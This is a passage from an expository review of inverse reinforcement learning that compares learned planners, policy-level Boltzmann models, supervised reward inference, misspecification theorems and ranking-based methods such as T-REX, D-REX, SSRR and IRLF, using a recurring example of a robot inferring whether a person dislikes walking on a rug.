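| Algorithm 2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Algorithm 2 without the near-optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
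| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But an exact calculation recovered 98.1 per cent from the optimal agent, about ten points more than either algorithm. Shah and colleagues conclude that the errors introduced by the network are much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and that a middle ground between learning from data and using known biases is needed for now.

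The full results look better for learning than this verdict suggests. The exact planner beat both algorithms on all six agents without noise, even the biased ones, but lost to both on five of the six noisy agents. The scoring also favoured the exact planner. A plan can earn nearly all the reward by finding the best square and staying there, so a biased agent that eventually reaches that square reveals enough for a good score. A score like this could easily miss a minor preference, such as a dislike of walking on the rug.

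The most informative result is the 2.6 per cent that Algorithm 2 scored without its near-optimal start. This version learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted, and its reward function was one of the worst. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it was the best predictor of the optimal agent's behaviour, getting 72 per cent of actions right, against 64 per cent with the start. The exact planner had the best reward function but predicted worst, at 26 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that a system can predict behaviour well with the wrong reward function, and here it happened in an ordinary training run.

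Newer evidence also supports the middle ground. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) fits a model built from established principles of memory and learning to 7 million choices from 137 experiments. The model predicted new sessions better than Centaur, a much larger language model trained on human choices, in 47 of 62 studies. This support is limited to prediction, because neither model infers what the participants valued.

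### One person, one policy

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, keep the Boltzmann rule but apply it to whole policies. They imagine someone who takes route A to work four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the observer's reward function is fixed, the ordinary rule treats each day as a fresh draw and still predicts route B on the fifth. People are more consistent than that, so Laidlaw and Dragan assume that a person in effect draws a policy once and then keeps to it:

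$$p(\pi)\propto\mu(\pi)\,\exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big)$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of the policy, and $\mu(\pi)$ is how likely each policy is before rewards are considered. The parameter α controls μ. When α is small, most policies are ones that nearly always repeat the same action when they return to a state. Laidlaw and Dragan set α to 0.2. As the observer sees more actions, Bayes' rule shifts the probability towards policies that fit them.

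Suppose the kitchen robot assumes that only steps matter, so the long route is worth 3 less than the short one. If β is 1 and each policy is scored by the expected reward of one trip, the robot gives the long route a probability of 12 per cent before the first trip and 74 per cent after seeing it on 8 of 10 trips. The ordinary rule gives 5 per cent both times.

Laidlaw and Dragan take the reward function as known and leave reward inference to future work, but the kitchen example shows how much their policy distribution could change that inference. Suppose the robot is deciding whether a person doesn't mind the rug or dislikes it as much as 6 extra steps. Under the ordinary rule, the ten trips favour the dislike by $e^{18}$, or about 66 million to one. Under the policy distribution they favour it by only 5.6 to one, because the trips may all come from a single habit. I find the second figure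 much more believable, since a false belief or a habit would also repeat from trip to trip. The policy distribution doesn't identify which explanation is right, but it stops the robot from counting one person's consistency as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Laidlaw and Dragan train two networks without human data. There are far too many policies to list, so the first network turns random lists of numbers into policies, and its training favours policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. They then run 50,000 of these policies once each and train the second network on the runs to predict the next action from earlier ones.

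A test on people used recordings of pairs playing the cooperative cooking game Overcooked in three kitchen layouts, for about three minutes each. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a behaviour-cloning model trained on other people's games.

Part of that success came from predicting that players would stand still, which they did most of the time, so even a version with no information about the reward did well. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these moments, the Boltzmann model improved but still did worse than the policy distribution, which was slightly less accurate than cloning. They also trained robot partners for a simulated human player. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, but remembering the player's earlier actions made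 little difference. Consistency improved the predictions, but the experiment doesn't show that a robot can use it to help an individual person better.

### From behaviour straight to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does not use a planner. It treats behaviour as a sign of what someone wants, even when the behaviour is not an attempt to get it. For example, someone who points at a cup on a high shelf is showing which cup they want, although pointing does not bring it down.

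Their training data consist of many tasks. Each has some recordings of behaviour and a separate sample of states, labelled with their true rewards. The labelled states need not appear in the recordings. A network $f$ condenses the recordings $T_1,\dots,T_N$ into a short list of numbers, and a second network $g$ combines this list with a state $S$ to predict its reward $R(S)$. Training minimises the average squared error:

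$$\min_{f,g}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(S,f(T_1,\dots,T_N))-R(S)\big)^2\Big]$$

For a new person, the robot runs the recordings through $f$ once and can then compute a reward for any state. It finds a policy for this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the method is Bayes-optimal in the limit of infinite data, if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best fit. The inferred reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. The best policy for that average has the highest expected true reward given the same evidence.

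The network's answer is therefore a best guess, which can be wrong. Suppose that half of the people in the training data who take the long route 8 times in 10 dislike the rug as much as walking 6 steps, while the other half use walking frames and don't mind the rug. If nothing else in the recordings distinguishes the two groups, the network infers a dislike of 3 steps for everyone. This is wrong for all of them and leaves the robot with no preference between the routes.

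The experiments used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The standard training set had 1,280 tasks, each usually with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled states. Schwarzer and colleagues scored the final policies by normalised goal proximity, averaged over time. Proximity is 1 at the goal and 0 at the starting distance.

In one test, the robot had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the recordings showed only an arm reaching towards the goal. Training on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for training on the true reward. Three imitation methods scored zero or less, which shows that copying the gesture doesn't move the object. These methods had no labelled rewards from other tasks, so the test doesn't show that they would do worse than reward inference if given the same information.

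Supervised Reward Inference performed better with consistent distortions than with random ones. In one condition, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal, and the method still scored 0.93 on reaching tasks, compared with 0.96 with the true reward. An observer who has learned that someone always points to the mirror image of the goal can locate the goal exactly. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that a known error can be informative.

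Schwarzer and colleagues also repeated Shah and colleagues' grid experiment, using a version of their own method that takes the whole policy as input. It recovered nearly all the available reward from every type of agent, and matched or beat Algorithm 1 on each. They suspect their method avoids the errors that build up from first learning a planner and then searching backwards through it. If so, the disappointing results of 2019 were largely due to the planner network, and labelled examples are more useful than they seemed.

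### Rewards that a policy can exploit

The inferred rewards sometimes had false peaks, and policies trained on them headed for a peak instead of the goal. This happened when the labelled states didn't cover the states a policy might explore. Picking and placing was especially difficult because its true reward combines a large bonus for success with small rewards for approaching and gripping the object. Squared error penalises mistakes about the bonus most, so the network fitted the bonus closely and the small rewards poorly, and the resulting policies often failed to grip the object. Schwarzer and colleagues countered this by gradually raising the share of pick-and-place states in the training samples from 5 to 20 per cent.

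In ordinary imitation learning, engineers can prevent such failures by keeping the policy close to the demonstrations. That doesn't work when the demonstrations are gestures or mistakes. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest labelling the states the policy visits and training again.

They also tried networks that predict the goal's position or the correct action instead of the reward. With only 80 training tasks, and 100 labelled states for each where the method needed them, the pick-and-place scores were 0.764 for goals, 0.702 for actions and 0.018 for rewards. A small error in a goal puts the object slightly off target, while a small error in a reward can change which policy is best. But learned actions can stop working when the environment changes, and a goal position can't represent a dislike of walking on the rug along the way.

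### The assumption in the labels

None of this contradicts the impossibility result, because the labelled rewards are the normative assumption it requires. The designer of a simulation wrote the reward function and so already has these labels, but for real people somebody has to decide what each person in the training data wanted.

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people to carry a cup across the kitchen as fast as they can, and labels every trip with a reward of −1 per step. Twenty of them walk around the rug anyway because they dislike stepping on it. The labels leave out this dislike, so the detours count as errors. A network trained on this data will infer that the next person who takes the detour doesn't mind the rug and is also making an error. Collecting more data in the same way would only strengthen this inference.

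Labels from the people themselves could do better, if they are accurate. With enough examples, a network might learn that people with walking frames also turn more widely or slow down at door sills, and use these clues to distinguish them from people who dislike the rug. This would be an advantage over a handwritten list of errors, because nobody would have to think of the clues in advance.

### From typical people to an unusual one

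No one seems to have published a test that uses a demonstrator model trained on typical people to infer what an atypical person wanted. The optimality proof for Supervised Reward Inference doesn't cover this case because it requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training data.

The closest evidence comes from simulations by Shah and colleagues, who applied networks trained on one type of agent to all the others. The damage was moderate when they applied a network trained on Boltzmann agents to the naive discounter with noise, but almost total when they applied one trained on optimal agents to a Boltzmann agent.

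Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen language models to predict human choices, using 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. All fourteen predicted new participants' choices in familiar experiments better than the best model without this training, but only three did so in new experiments. The new participants came from the same studies as the old ones, so the results provide little evidence about unusual people.

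Psychiatric studies show that a model adequate for most people can do worst for those who differ from them. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had 101 people choose repeatedly between two buttons that sometimes delivered a snack. Healthy and depressed participants were less likely to press the same button again after a reward, but reward had no clear effect on those with bipolar disorder. The researchers trained a separate network for each group and tested it on members of that group whose data had been left out of training. In *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, a flexible network outperformed a standard learning model on a similar task, mainly because it better predicted the choices of bipolar and depressed participants.

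A robot could start from a model of typical people and adapt it to one person. Researchers have done this in chess, using large collections of games. According to *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), personalised models predict a player's moves, from the best to serious blunders, better than a general model does. So blunders can be as characteristic of a person as good moves, and people don't necessarily prefer the actions they repeat.

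Adapting a model to one chess player used to take about 5,000 games, and with 1,000 games the personalised model did worse than the general one. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports a gain of 1.9 percentage points from 20 games. Twenty games is a more realistic amount of data for a household robot, but the gain is small, and chess players share a known goal, which people at home may not.

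*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a collection of experiments with 208,021 participants that includes their ages, nationalities and questionnaire answers. Researchers could use it to train a model on the typical majority and test how well it predicts everyone else's behavior. To test reward inference too, they would need a record of what those people wanted.

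## What a wrong model of the demonstrator costs

A demonstrator model will never match a real person exactly, whether a researcher writes it by hand or a network learns it. Skalse and Abate conclude that even tiny errors in the model can ruin the inference of the reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measure errors differently and allow different reward functions.

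### When two reward functions count as close

Let $f$ be the demonstrator model that the observer assumes, and $g$ the way the person really turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward function is $R^*$, an observer with unlimited data learns the policy $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward function $R_h$ from which $f$ produces the same policy. Skalse and Abate call $f$ ε-robust to misspecification with $g$ if

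$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)\;\Rightarrow\;d(R_h,R^*)\le\varepsilon$$

for every pair of reward functions, where $d$ is the distance between them. They also require that $f$ is accurate to within ε when it is the right model, that it can reproduce any behaviour $g$ produces, and that $f$ and $g$ differ.

Comparing two reward functions number by number would be misleading. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but not what the person prefers. A reward function with tiny values and its negative are almost equal numerically, yet they recommend opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance called STARC, which ignores three harmless changes: multiplying by a positive number, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. To compute it, they replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by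 shaping and such moves, then rescale the result to length 1. If $s(R)$ is the result, then

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\,\lVert s(R_1)-s(R_2)\rVert_2$$

Two reward functions at a distance of 0 rank all policies in the same order, and at a distance of 1 they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs have a distance close to 0.5, which means they are nearly unrelated. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

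### Which errors the standard models tolerate

For Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation, Skalse and Abate prove that $f$ is ε-robust to a different model $g$ exactly when

$$g(R)=f(t(R)),\qquad d(R,t(R))\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } R$$

Here $t$ is a rule that turns one reward function into another. A person can depart from the model only by behaving as it predicts for someone with nearly the same reward function.

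A wrong β passes this test with an error of zero, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does serious harm, but their observer had limited data, while Skalse and Abate's knows the whole policy and can rescale every reward. The kitchen robot couldn't rescale every reward, because its model fixed the penalty for a step at 1. It estimated the dislike of the rug at 3.3 steps with β = 5 and 5.8 steps with β = 0.5. Under both estimates, the long route is better when the detour takes 3 extra steps, but when it takes 5, the long route is better only under the second.

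Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model tolerates much more misspecification if the robot needs only the best policy and not the full ranking. It then works for anyone who, in every situation, takes each action at least occasionally and the best one most often, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. Random slips usually meet this condition, but giving in to the donut shop on most trips doesn't. The optimality model tolerates no misspecification in either case. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), written for a general audience, Skalse and Abate describe the Boltzmann model as robust to "at least moderate misspecification" and place causal entropy maximisation between it and the optimality model.

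Skalse and Abate also prove that the observer can't guarantee a STARC error below 1, the largest possible, even if people always behave very nearly as the model predicts. The theorem covers models in which small changes in the reward function produce only small changes in predicted behaviour, such as the Boltzmann model. Suppose one person takes the long route 50.1 per cent of the time and another 49.9 per cent. They behave almost identically but prefer opposite routes, so a tiny error in the predicted behaviour can reverse the inferred preference.

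At β = 1, a person who chooses the long route 50.1 per cent of the time prefers it by only 0.004 steps, so a robot that takes the short one does them almost no harm. Under STARC, this is still the worst possible error, because the metric rescales both reward functions to the same length. Skalse and Abate considered excluding reward functions with very small values, but that doesn't remove the problem, because potential shaping can make the values large without strengthening the person's preference.

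### A slippery floor

Assuming the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities is more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if either differs at all from the truth, the observer can't guarantee a STARC error below 0.5. This holds for all three standard models and for most others that discount exponentially. Researchers' estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so the assumed discount factor is unlikely to be exactly right.

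Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with transition probabilities on a grid whose edges wrap around. On a dry floor, someone who steers right goes straight to the right. On a slippery floor they go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down, each with probability one third, and the other directions work in the same way. Consider two reward functions with made-up values:

| Direction of the step | Reward function A | Reward function B |
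|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, steering right earns an average of $(1+1+1)/3=1$ under A and $(-1+2+2)/3=1$ under B. The averages also agree for every other direction, so A and B produce identical behaviour. On the dry floor, steering right earns 1 under A and −1 under B, and the two reward functions are exact opposites.

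Now suppose the person's reward function is B, and the floor is dry but they believe it is slippery, so they steer right. A robot that assumes they know the floor is dry can infer A and will then help them go right, even though they would want to go left if they knew the truth.

The example also suggests that a smaller mismatch is less likely to cause such an extreme error, because it would take a stranger reward function to do so. If a step went diagonally only 1 time in 100, B would have to give 199 for a diagonal step to the right to keep the average at 1. The same is true of a wrong discount factor. Suppose a robot assumes γ = 0.90 for someone whose γ is 0.91. A bonus of $0.90x$ for stepping into a doorway and a deduction of $x$ for stepping out of it cancel at the robot's discount factor, but at the person's discount factor they leave a loss of $0.01x$. That loss is trivial if $x$ is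 5, but it equals 10 steps if $x$ is 1,000.

As with potential shaping in general, this error does no harm until the robot plans with a different discount factor or in a different kitchen.

Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding extreme reward functions might avoid some of these results. Their longer paper shows that the observer has to exclude them from the candidates it can infer, as well as assume that the person's own reward function is ordinary, because every reward function has drastically different ones that the observer can't distinguish from it. This works only if the person's true reward function remains among the candidates, and an unusual person's is the most likely to be excluded.

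### A small error in the worst place

Hong and colleagues assume an observer who chooses the reward weights θ that make the recorded actions most probable. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true weights, and the model error as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities differ more from the true ones.

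The pessimistic theorem applies to continuous actions, such as where along a table someone puts a cup. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a demonstrator whose behavior is as close to the model as we like in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible.

In a simple case, the cup's position on the table runs from 0 to 1, and θ represents which end the person prefers. Their θ is close to 0, but they greatly overvalue a tiny strip around position 1. The robot's only evidence comes from inside that strip. It sees the cup at 1 and wrongly infers that θ is close to 1. This happens even though the model error is small, since the strip is too narrow to change the person's overall behaviour much.

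The construction is contrived because the strip has to lie exactly where the robot happened to see the cup. It also has to be so narrow that the person would rarely put the cup there, even though each point inside it is more likely than any point outside. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely in practice.

Their optimistic theorem rules out these sudden jumps by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, if a higher reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, a still higher reward must not make them switch back. The logarithm of each action's probability must also curve downwards by at least some amount $c$ as the reward weights change. If the person's policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed model $\tilde\pi$ both meet this condition, then

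$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert_2^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the average squared reward error, and the expectation on the right is taken over the states the person visits. Halving the model error halves this bound.

The limit is less useful when $c$ is small. In the rug example at β = 1, $c$ can't exceed the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ across the dislikes the robot considers, where $p$ is the modelled probability of the long route. If those dislikes range from 0 to 6 steps, $2/c$ is at least 44. If they range up to 10 steps, $2/c$ is at least about 2,200. A very consistent person's choices barely change as the reward changes, so even a small model error could hide a large reward error.

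Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the KL divergence for a wrong discount factor and for false beliefs about transitions, but these limits can be very loose. In their gridworld, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the formula gives a limit of about 670 for a person whose discount factor is 0.97. That allows almost any behaviour, so the experiments are better evidence than the guarantee.

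### What the experiments measured

The gridworlds contained a distant goal worth 3, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and lava. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. The observer assumed they were noisily optimal and inferred the value of the goal. Hong and colleagues calculated exactly how often each demonstrator would visit each state, so there was no sampling error. In all three layouts, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward.

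They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position. The demonstrators misjudged the effect of engine power or had not finished learning to fly. They then collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained one network to imitate all 10 and used it as the true human policy. As the observer's model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy, the observer inferred the pad's position more accurately.

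This is encouraging, but it comes from a single experiment with ten people. The reward function had one unknown number, and the experimenters had told the players what to aim for. The final model in the series was the human policy itself, so its error had to be small. The steady decrease in error across the earlier models, without sudden jumps, is more informative. Because the researchers pooled the games, the experiment can't show how large the error would be for any one player.

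### Weighing the two accounts

Hong and colleagues' optimistic theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's pessimistic ones about discounting and transitions, because it assumes that exactly one reward function fits the data best. That assumption excludes reward changes that don't show in the data, such as potential shaping, which cause the large errors in Skalse and Abate's proofs. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real problems, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a 3-by-3 grid where strong log-concavity fails, because going up is the best move when the reward parameter θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between.

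Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function, including one that gives 199 for a diagonal slip. Hong and colleagues' results are probably a better guide to typical errors for a robot that considers only a few sensible features, provided that those features include what the person cares about. But Chan and colleagues found that large errors can occur without an adversary when they treated simulated people's biases as noise.

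Newer work by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supports this intermediate position. They let the observer choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. They prove that the learned reward transfers to other environments, and that an imperfect expert adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short. For this guarantee, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with bounded weights, and that the observer knows the transition probabilities. These assumptions avoid two of the main sources of trouble in Skalse and Abate's theorems.

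### A model of the majority applied to one person

A demonstrator model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about someone unusual. Suppose a robot's model fits 19 of 20 people perfectly. The twentieth is the person with the walking frame, who doesn't dislike the rug, so the model gives them a 5 per cent probability of taking the long route. They actually take it 80 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is about 1.9 nats for this person and 0 for everyone else, so the average is just under 0.1. An engineer who checked only the average might consider the model good enough.

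More trips by the same person give the robot more reason to be confident in its wrong estimate without making the estimate more accurate. At β = 1, the robot estimates the dislike at 4.39 steps when the truth is 0. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.8 steps after 10 trips and about 0.08 steps after 1,000 trips with the same frequencies. Skalse and Abate's theorems assume unlimited data, so the errors they describe remain even after the observer has seen everything the person would do.

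The error from a wrong model sometimes shrinks over time. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, the demonstrator is learning which of four options gives the most reward, and the observer starts with a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's initial uncertainty. The resulting error is largest at first and generally shrinks as the demonstrator's experience outweighs their initial beliefs. The walking frame, by contrast, affects every trip equally.

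A good fit doesn't rule out the problem either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the model of behaviour is wrong, the fitted reward is still well defined but may differ from the person's actual reward.

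## Recovering the goal from poor and failed demonstrations

Because a demonstrator model can be wrong in many ways, some researchers replace most of it with information about how good the demonstrations are. Someone tells the robot which of two trips was better, which trips failed, or how far a person's trips fall short of ideal. The robot then looks for a reward function that agrees with these judgements. Since that reward function doesn't have to make the demonstrations look nearly optimal, the robot can in principle do better than the people it learned from.

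### Learning from rankings

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns from a list of demonstrations in order from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward, and $\hat R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total along a run τ. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

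$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log\frac{\exp\hat R_\theta(\tau_j)}{\exp\hat R_\theta(\tau_i)+\exp\hat R_\theta(\tau_j)}$$

where $\tau_i\prec\tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$. The fraction is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, for a choice between two runs. T-REX therefore still contains a model of human choice, but it describes the judge instead of the demonstrator. A clumsy demonstrator does little harm if the judge can tell a good run from a bad one.

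Suppose the person with the cup says that a long trip was better than a short one. If crossing the rug is as bad as $w$ steps, the loss for this pair is $\log(1+e^{3-w})$, which is 0.69 at $w=3$, 0.05 at $w=6$, and keeps falling as $w$ grows. The ranking therefore shows that crossing the rug is worse for the person than 3 steps, but not how much worse. If the person makes the comparison ten times and prefers the long trip in eight, the loss is lowest at $w=4.39$, the same estimate that the ten trips gave. Rankings add the most information to demonstrations when people judge trips more reliably than they make them.

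Twelve runs give only 66 pairs to compare, so T-REX trains on thousands of short snippets and gives each one the rank of the run it came from. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy for the learned reward. In tests on eight Atari games, with partly trained programs as demonstrators, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four.

A high score doesn't prove that T-REX learned the right reward. In Q\*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, yet the policy scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800. The policy had learned a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that didn't appear in any demonstration.

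Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players, which they ranked by the players' true scores:

| Game | Best novice run | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

T-REX failed in the two games that involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives. Household tasks often have several objectives too.

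True scores aren't available for most tasks, so the team asked online workers to compare videos of the programs' runs. The workers agreed with the true order in 59 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. T-REX also worked fairly well in simulated walking tasks when the team ranked a learning program's runs by date, assuming that later runs were better.

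### When a learner can beat its teacher

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out a condition under which the learned policy is certain to do better than the demonstrations. They assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The condition is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(D)\;>\;e_\Phi+\frac{2e_R}{1-\gamma}$$

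Here $J(\pi^*)$ is the total discounted reward of the best possible policy and $J(D)$ is the demonstrations' average, both under the true reward. $e_R$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and $e_\Phi$ is the largest difference, for any single feature, between the amounts that the learned policy and the best policy accumulate. With γ = 0.9 and $e_R=0.1$, the demonstrations must fall short of the best policy by more than 2, even if $e_\Phi$ is zero.

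A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet, because there is more room for improvement. Someone who always takes the long route because they dislike the rug leaves no room for improvement, so the left side is zero and the condition cannot hold. A robot that shortens this person's trips by crossing the rug makes them worse by the person's own reward function.

Brown and colleagues also show why rankings reduce ambiguity. Rankings rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because it would score every run the same. Each comparison also rules out the weights that would reverse it. If the comparisons were random, each would on average halve the remaining set of reward functions, so seven would remove about 99 per cent of the original set. Real comparisons are less varied. In the kitchen, every comparison of a long trip with a short one tests only whether $w$ is above or below 3.

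### Rankings made from noise

Their method, D-REX, does without a judge. It first clones the demonstrator's policy, then makes the clone act at random with probability η:

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)+\eta\,U(a)$$

$U$ gives every action the same probability. D-REX runs the clone at several noise levels η, ranks less noisy runs above noisier ones, and passes the rankings to T-REX. It assumes the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes the clone worse. Under these assumptions, a feature is probably bad if it becomes more common as noise increases, and probably good if it becomes rarer.

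D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks when the demonstrators were partly trained programs. It scored 77 and 418 per cent higher on two simulated robots, and 39 per cent higher on average in six Atari games. That average excludes Q\*bert, where D-REX exploited a loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

D-REX treats an unusual person better than a ranking by housemates might. Suppose noise affects only the choice of route, and the clone crosses the rug in 20 per cent of trips without noise and in 50 per cent when it chooses at random. D-REX would infer that crossing the rug is bad, which is right if the person dislikes crossing it. But it would infer the same if the person avoided the rug because they wrongly believed it was wet. Adding noise can expose random-looking mistakes, but the clone copies systematic errors, and D-REX ranks the clone's noise-free behaviour highest.

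Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found a different flaw in D-REX. With one run at each of three noise levels, its loss is lowest when the middle run's reward is exactly halfway between the other two. This is true whether the noise levels are 0, 50 and 100 per cent or 0, 1 and 100 per cent, although 1 per cent noise usually does far less damage than 50 per cent.

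They measured the real relationship by adding noise to well-trained programs in ten games and robot tasks. An S-shaped curve with four parameters fitted it almost perfectly:

$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+\exp(-k(\eta-x_0))}+y_0$$

The parameters $c$ and $y_0$ set the curve's height, $x_0$ its midpoint and $k$ its steepness. The curve explained 99.6 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with 81.2 per cent under D-REX's assumption.

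Their method, SSRR, has three steps. An existing IRL algorithm learns a first reward and policy from the demonstrations. SSRR then adds noise to this policy, scores the noisy runs with the first reward, and fits the curve to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward so that each run's total matches the curve at its noise level:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\sigma(\eta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

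The curve smooths out random errors in the first reward. On three simulated robots, the final reward's correlations with the true reward were 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for standard D-REX. Part of this advantage came from training the first policy with noise. When D-REX was given the same runs, its correlation rose to 0.88 on the second robot but fell to 0.20 on the third.

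Chen and colleagues also guided a robot arm through five deliberately weak table-tennis strokes. After training, its successful strokes sent the ball back 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations and with more topspin. About three quarters of its attempts succeeded, compared with one in five for the IRL algorithm that SSRR starts from. The team could check the improvement because the aim of a topspin stroke is well known, but they couldn't have done so for somebody who preferred a slow return. REPRESENT, a later method for separating shared goals from personal styles, builds on SSRR.

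Adding noise is a limited way to generate bad examples. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that the effect of noise depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and that noisy runs don't cover all the ways of doing a task badly. Pan and colleagues add that in complex tasks performance may not fall steadily as noise increases, and that D-REX assumes all the demonstrations are of similar quality.

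### Failures as contrast

People also produce genuine bad examples when they fail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) uses two sets of demonstrations, successes $D$ and failures $F$, which somebody has to label. Its method, IRLF, extends causal entropy IRL to look for a policy whose average feature counts match those of the successes and differ from those of the failures.

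The reward weights are the sum of two lists, $w^D+w^F$. In each round, IRLF finds the policy π for the current weights and updates them:

$$w^D\leftarrow w^D-\alpha\,(\mu^{\pi}_D-\tilde\mu_D),\qquad w^F=\frac{\mu^{\pi}_F-\tilde\mu_F}{\lambda}$$

$\tilde\mu_D$ and $\tilde\mu_F$ are the average feature counts in the two sets. $\mu^\pi_D$ and $\mu^\pi_F$ are the policy's counts from the same starting points, and α is the size of each adjustment. If λ is 0.5 and the policy crosses the rug in 20 per cent of trips, while every failed trip crossed it, then $w^F$ for the rug is $(0.2-1)/0.5=-1.6$. This penalty makes the next policy cross the rug less often. IRLF starts with a large λ, so the failures have almost no effect at first, and gradually reduces it.

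A failed trip usually gets some things right. Suppose the person spills the tea on some trips, but takes the long route equally often whether or not they spill. As the policy comes to match the successful trips, its choice of route also matches the failed ones, so the part of $w^F$ for the route shrinks towards zero. IRLF can then penalise spilling without penalising the long route. With only a few failures, though, the long route could be more common among them by chance, and IRLF could then penalise it too.

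Shiarlis and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. IRLF learned a better policy than ordinary causal entropy IRL, even when the failed runs also reached the target. The failures helped most when the successes showed only how to reach the target and the failures showed only collisions, because the successes alone gave no reason to avoid the obstacle. In a separate test, the successes already showed the robot avoiding the obstacle, but five failures still helped when the successes covered 2,000 starting situations.

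They also recorded 47 runs in which an expert steered a real robot politely towards someone. For safety, they collected 59 failures in a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. They had no true reward to compare with, so they fitted one reward to each set, treated these two rewards as the true ones, and generated new demonstrations from them. IRLF again did better than ordinary IRL. But a driver who hits people on purpose has a different goal from one who tries to avoid them and fails, so this is only weak evidence about real failures.

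### A limit on how far each person falls short

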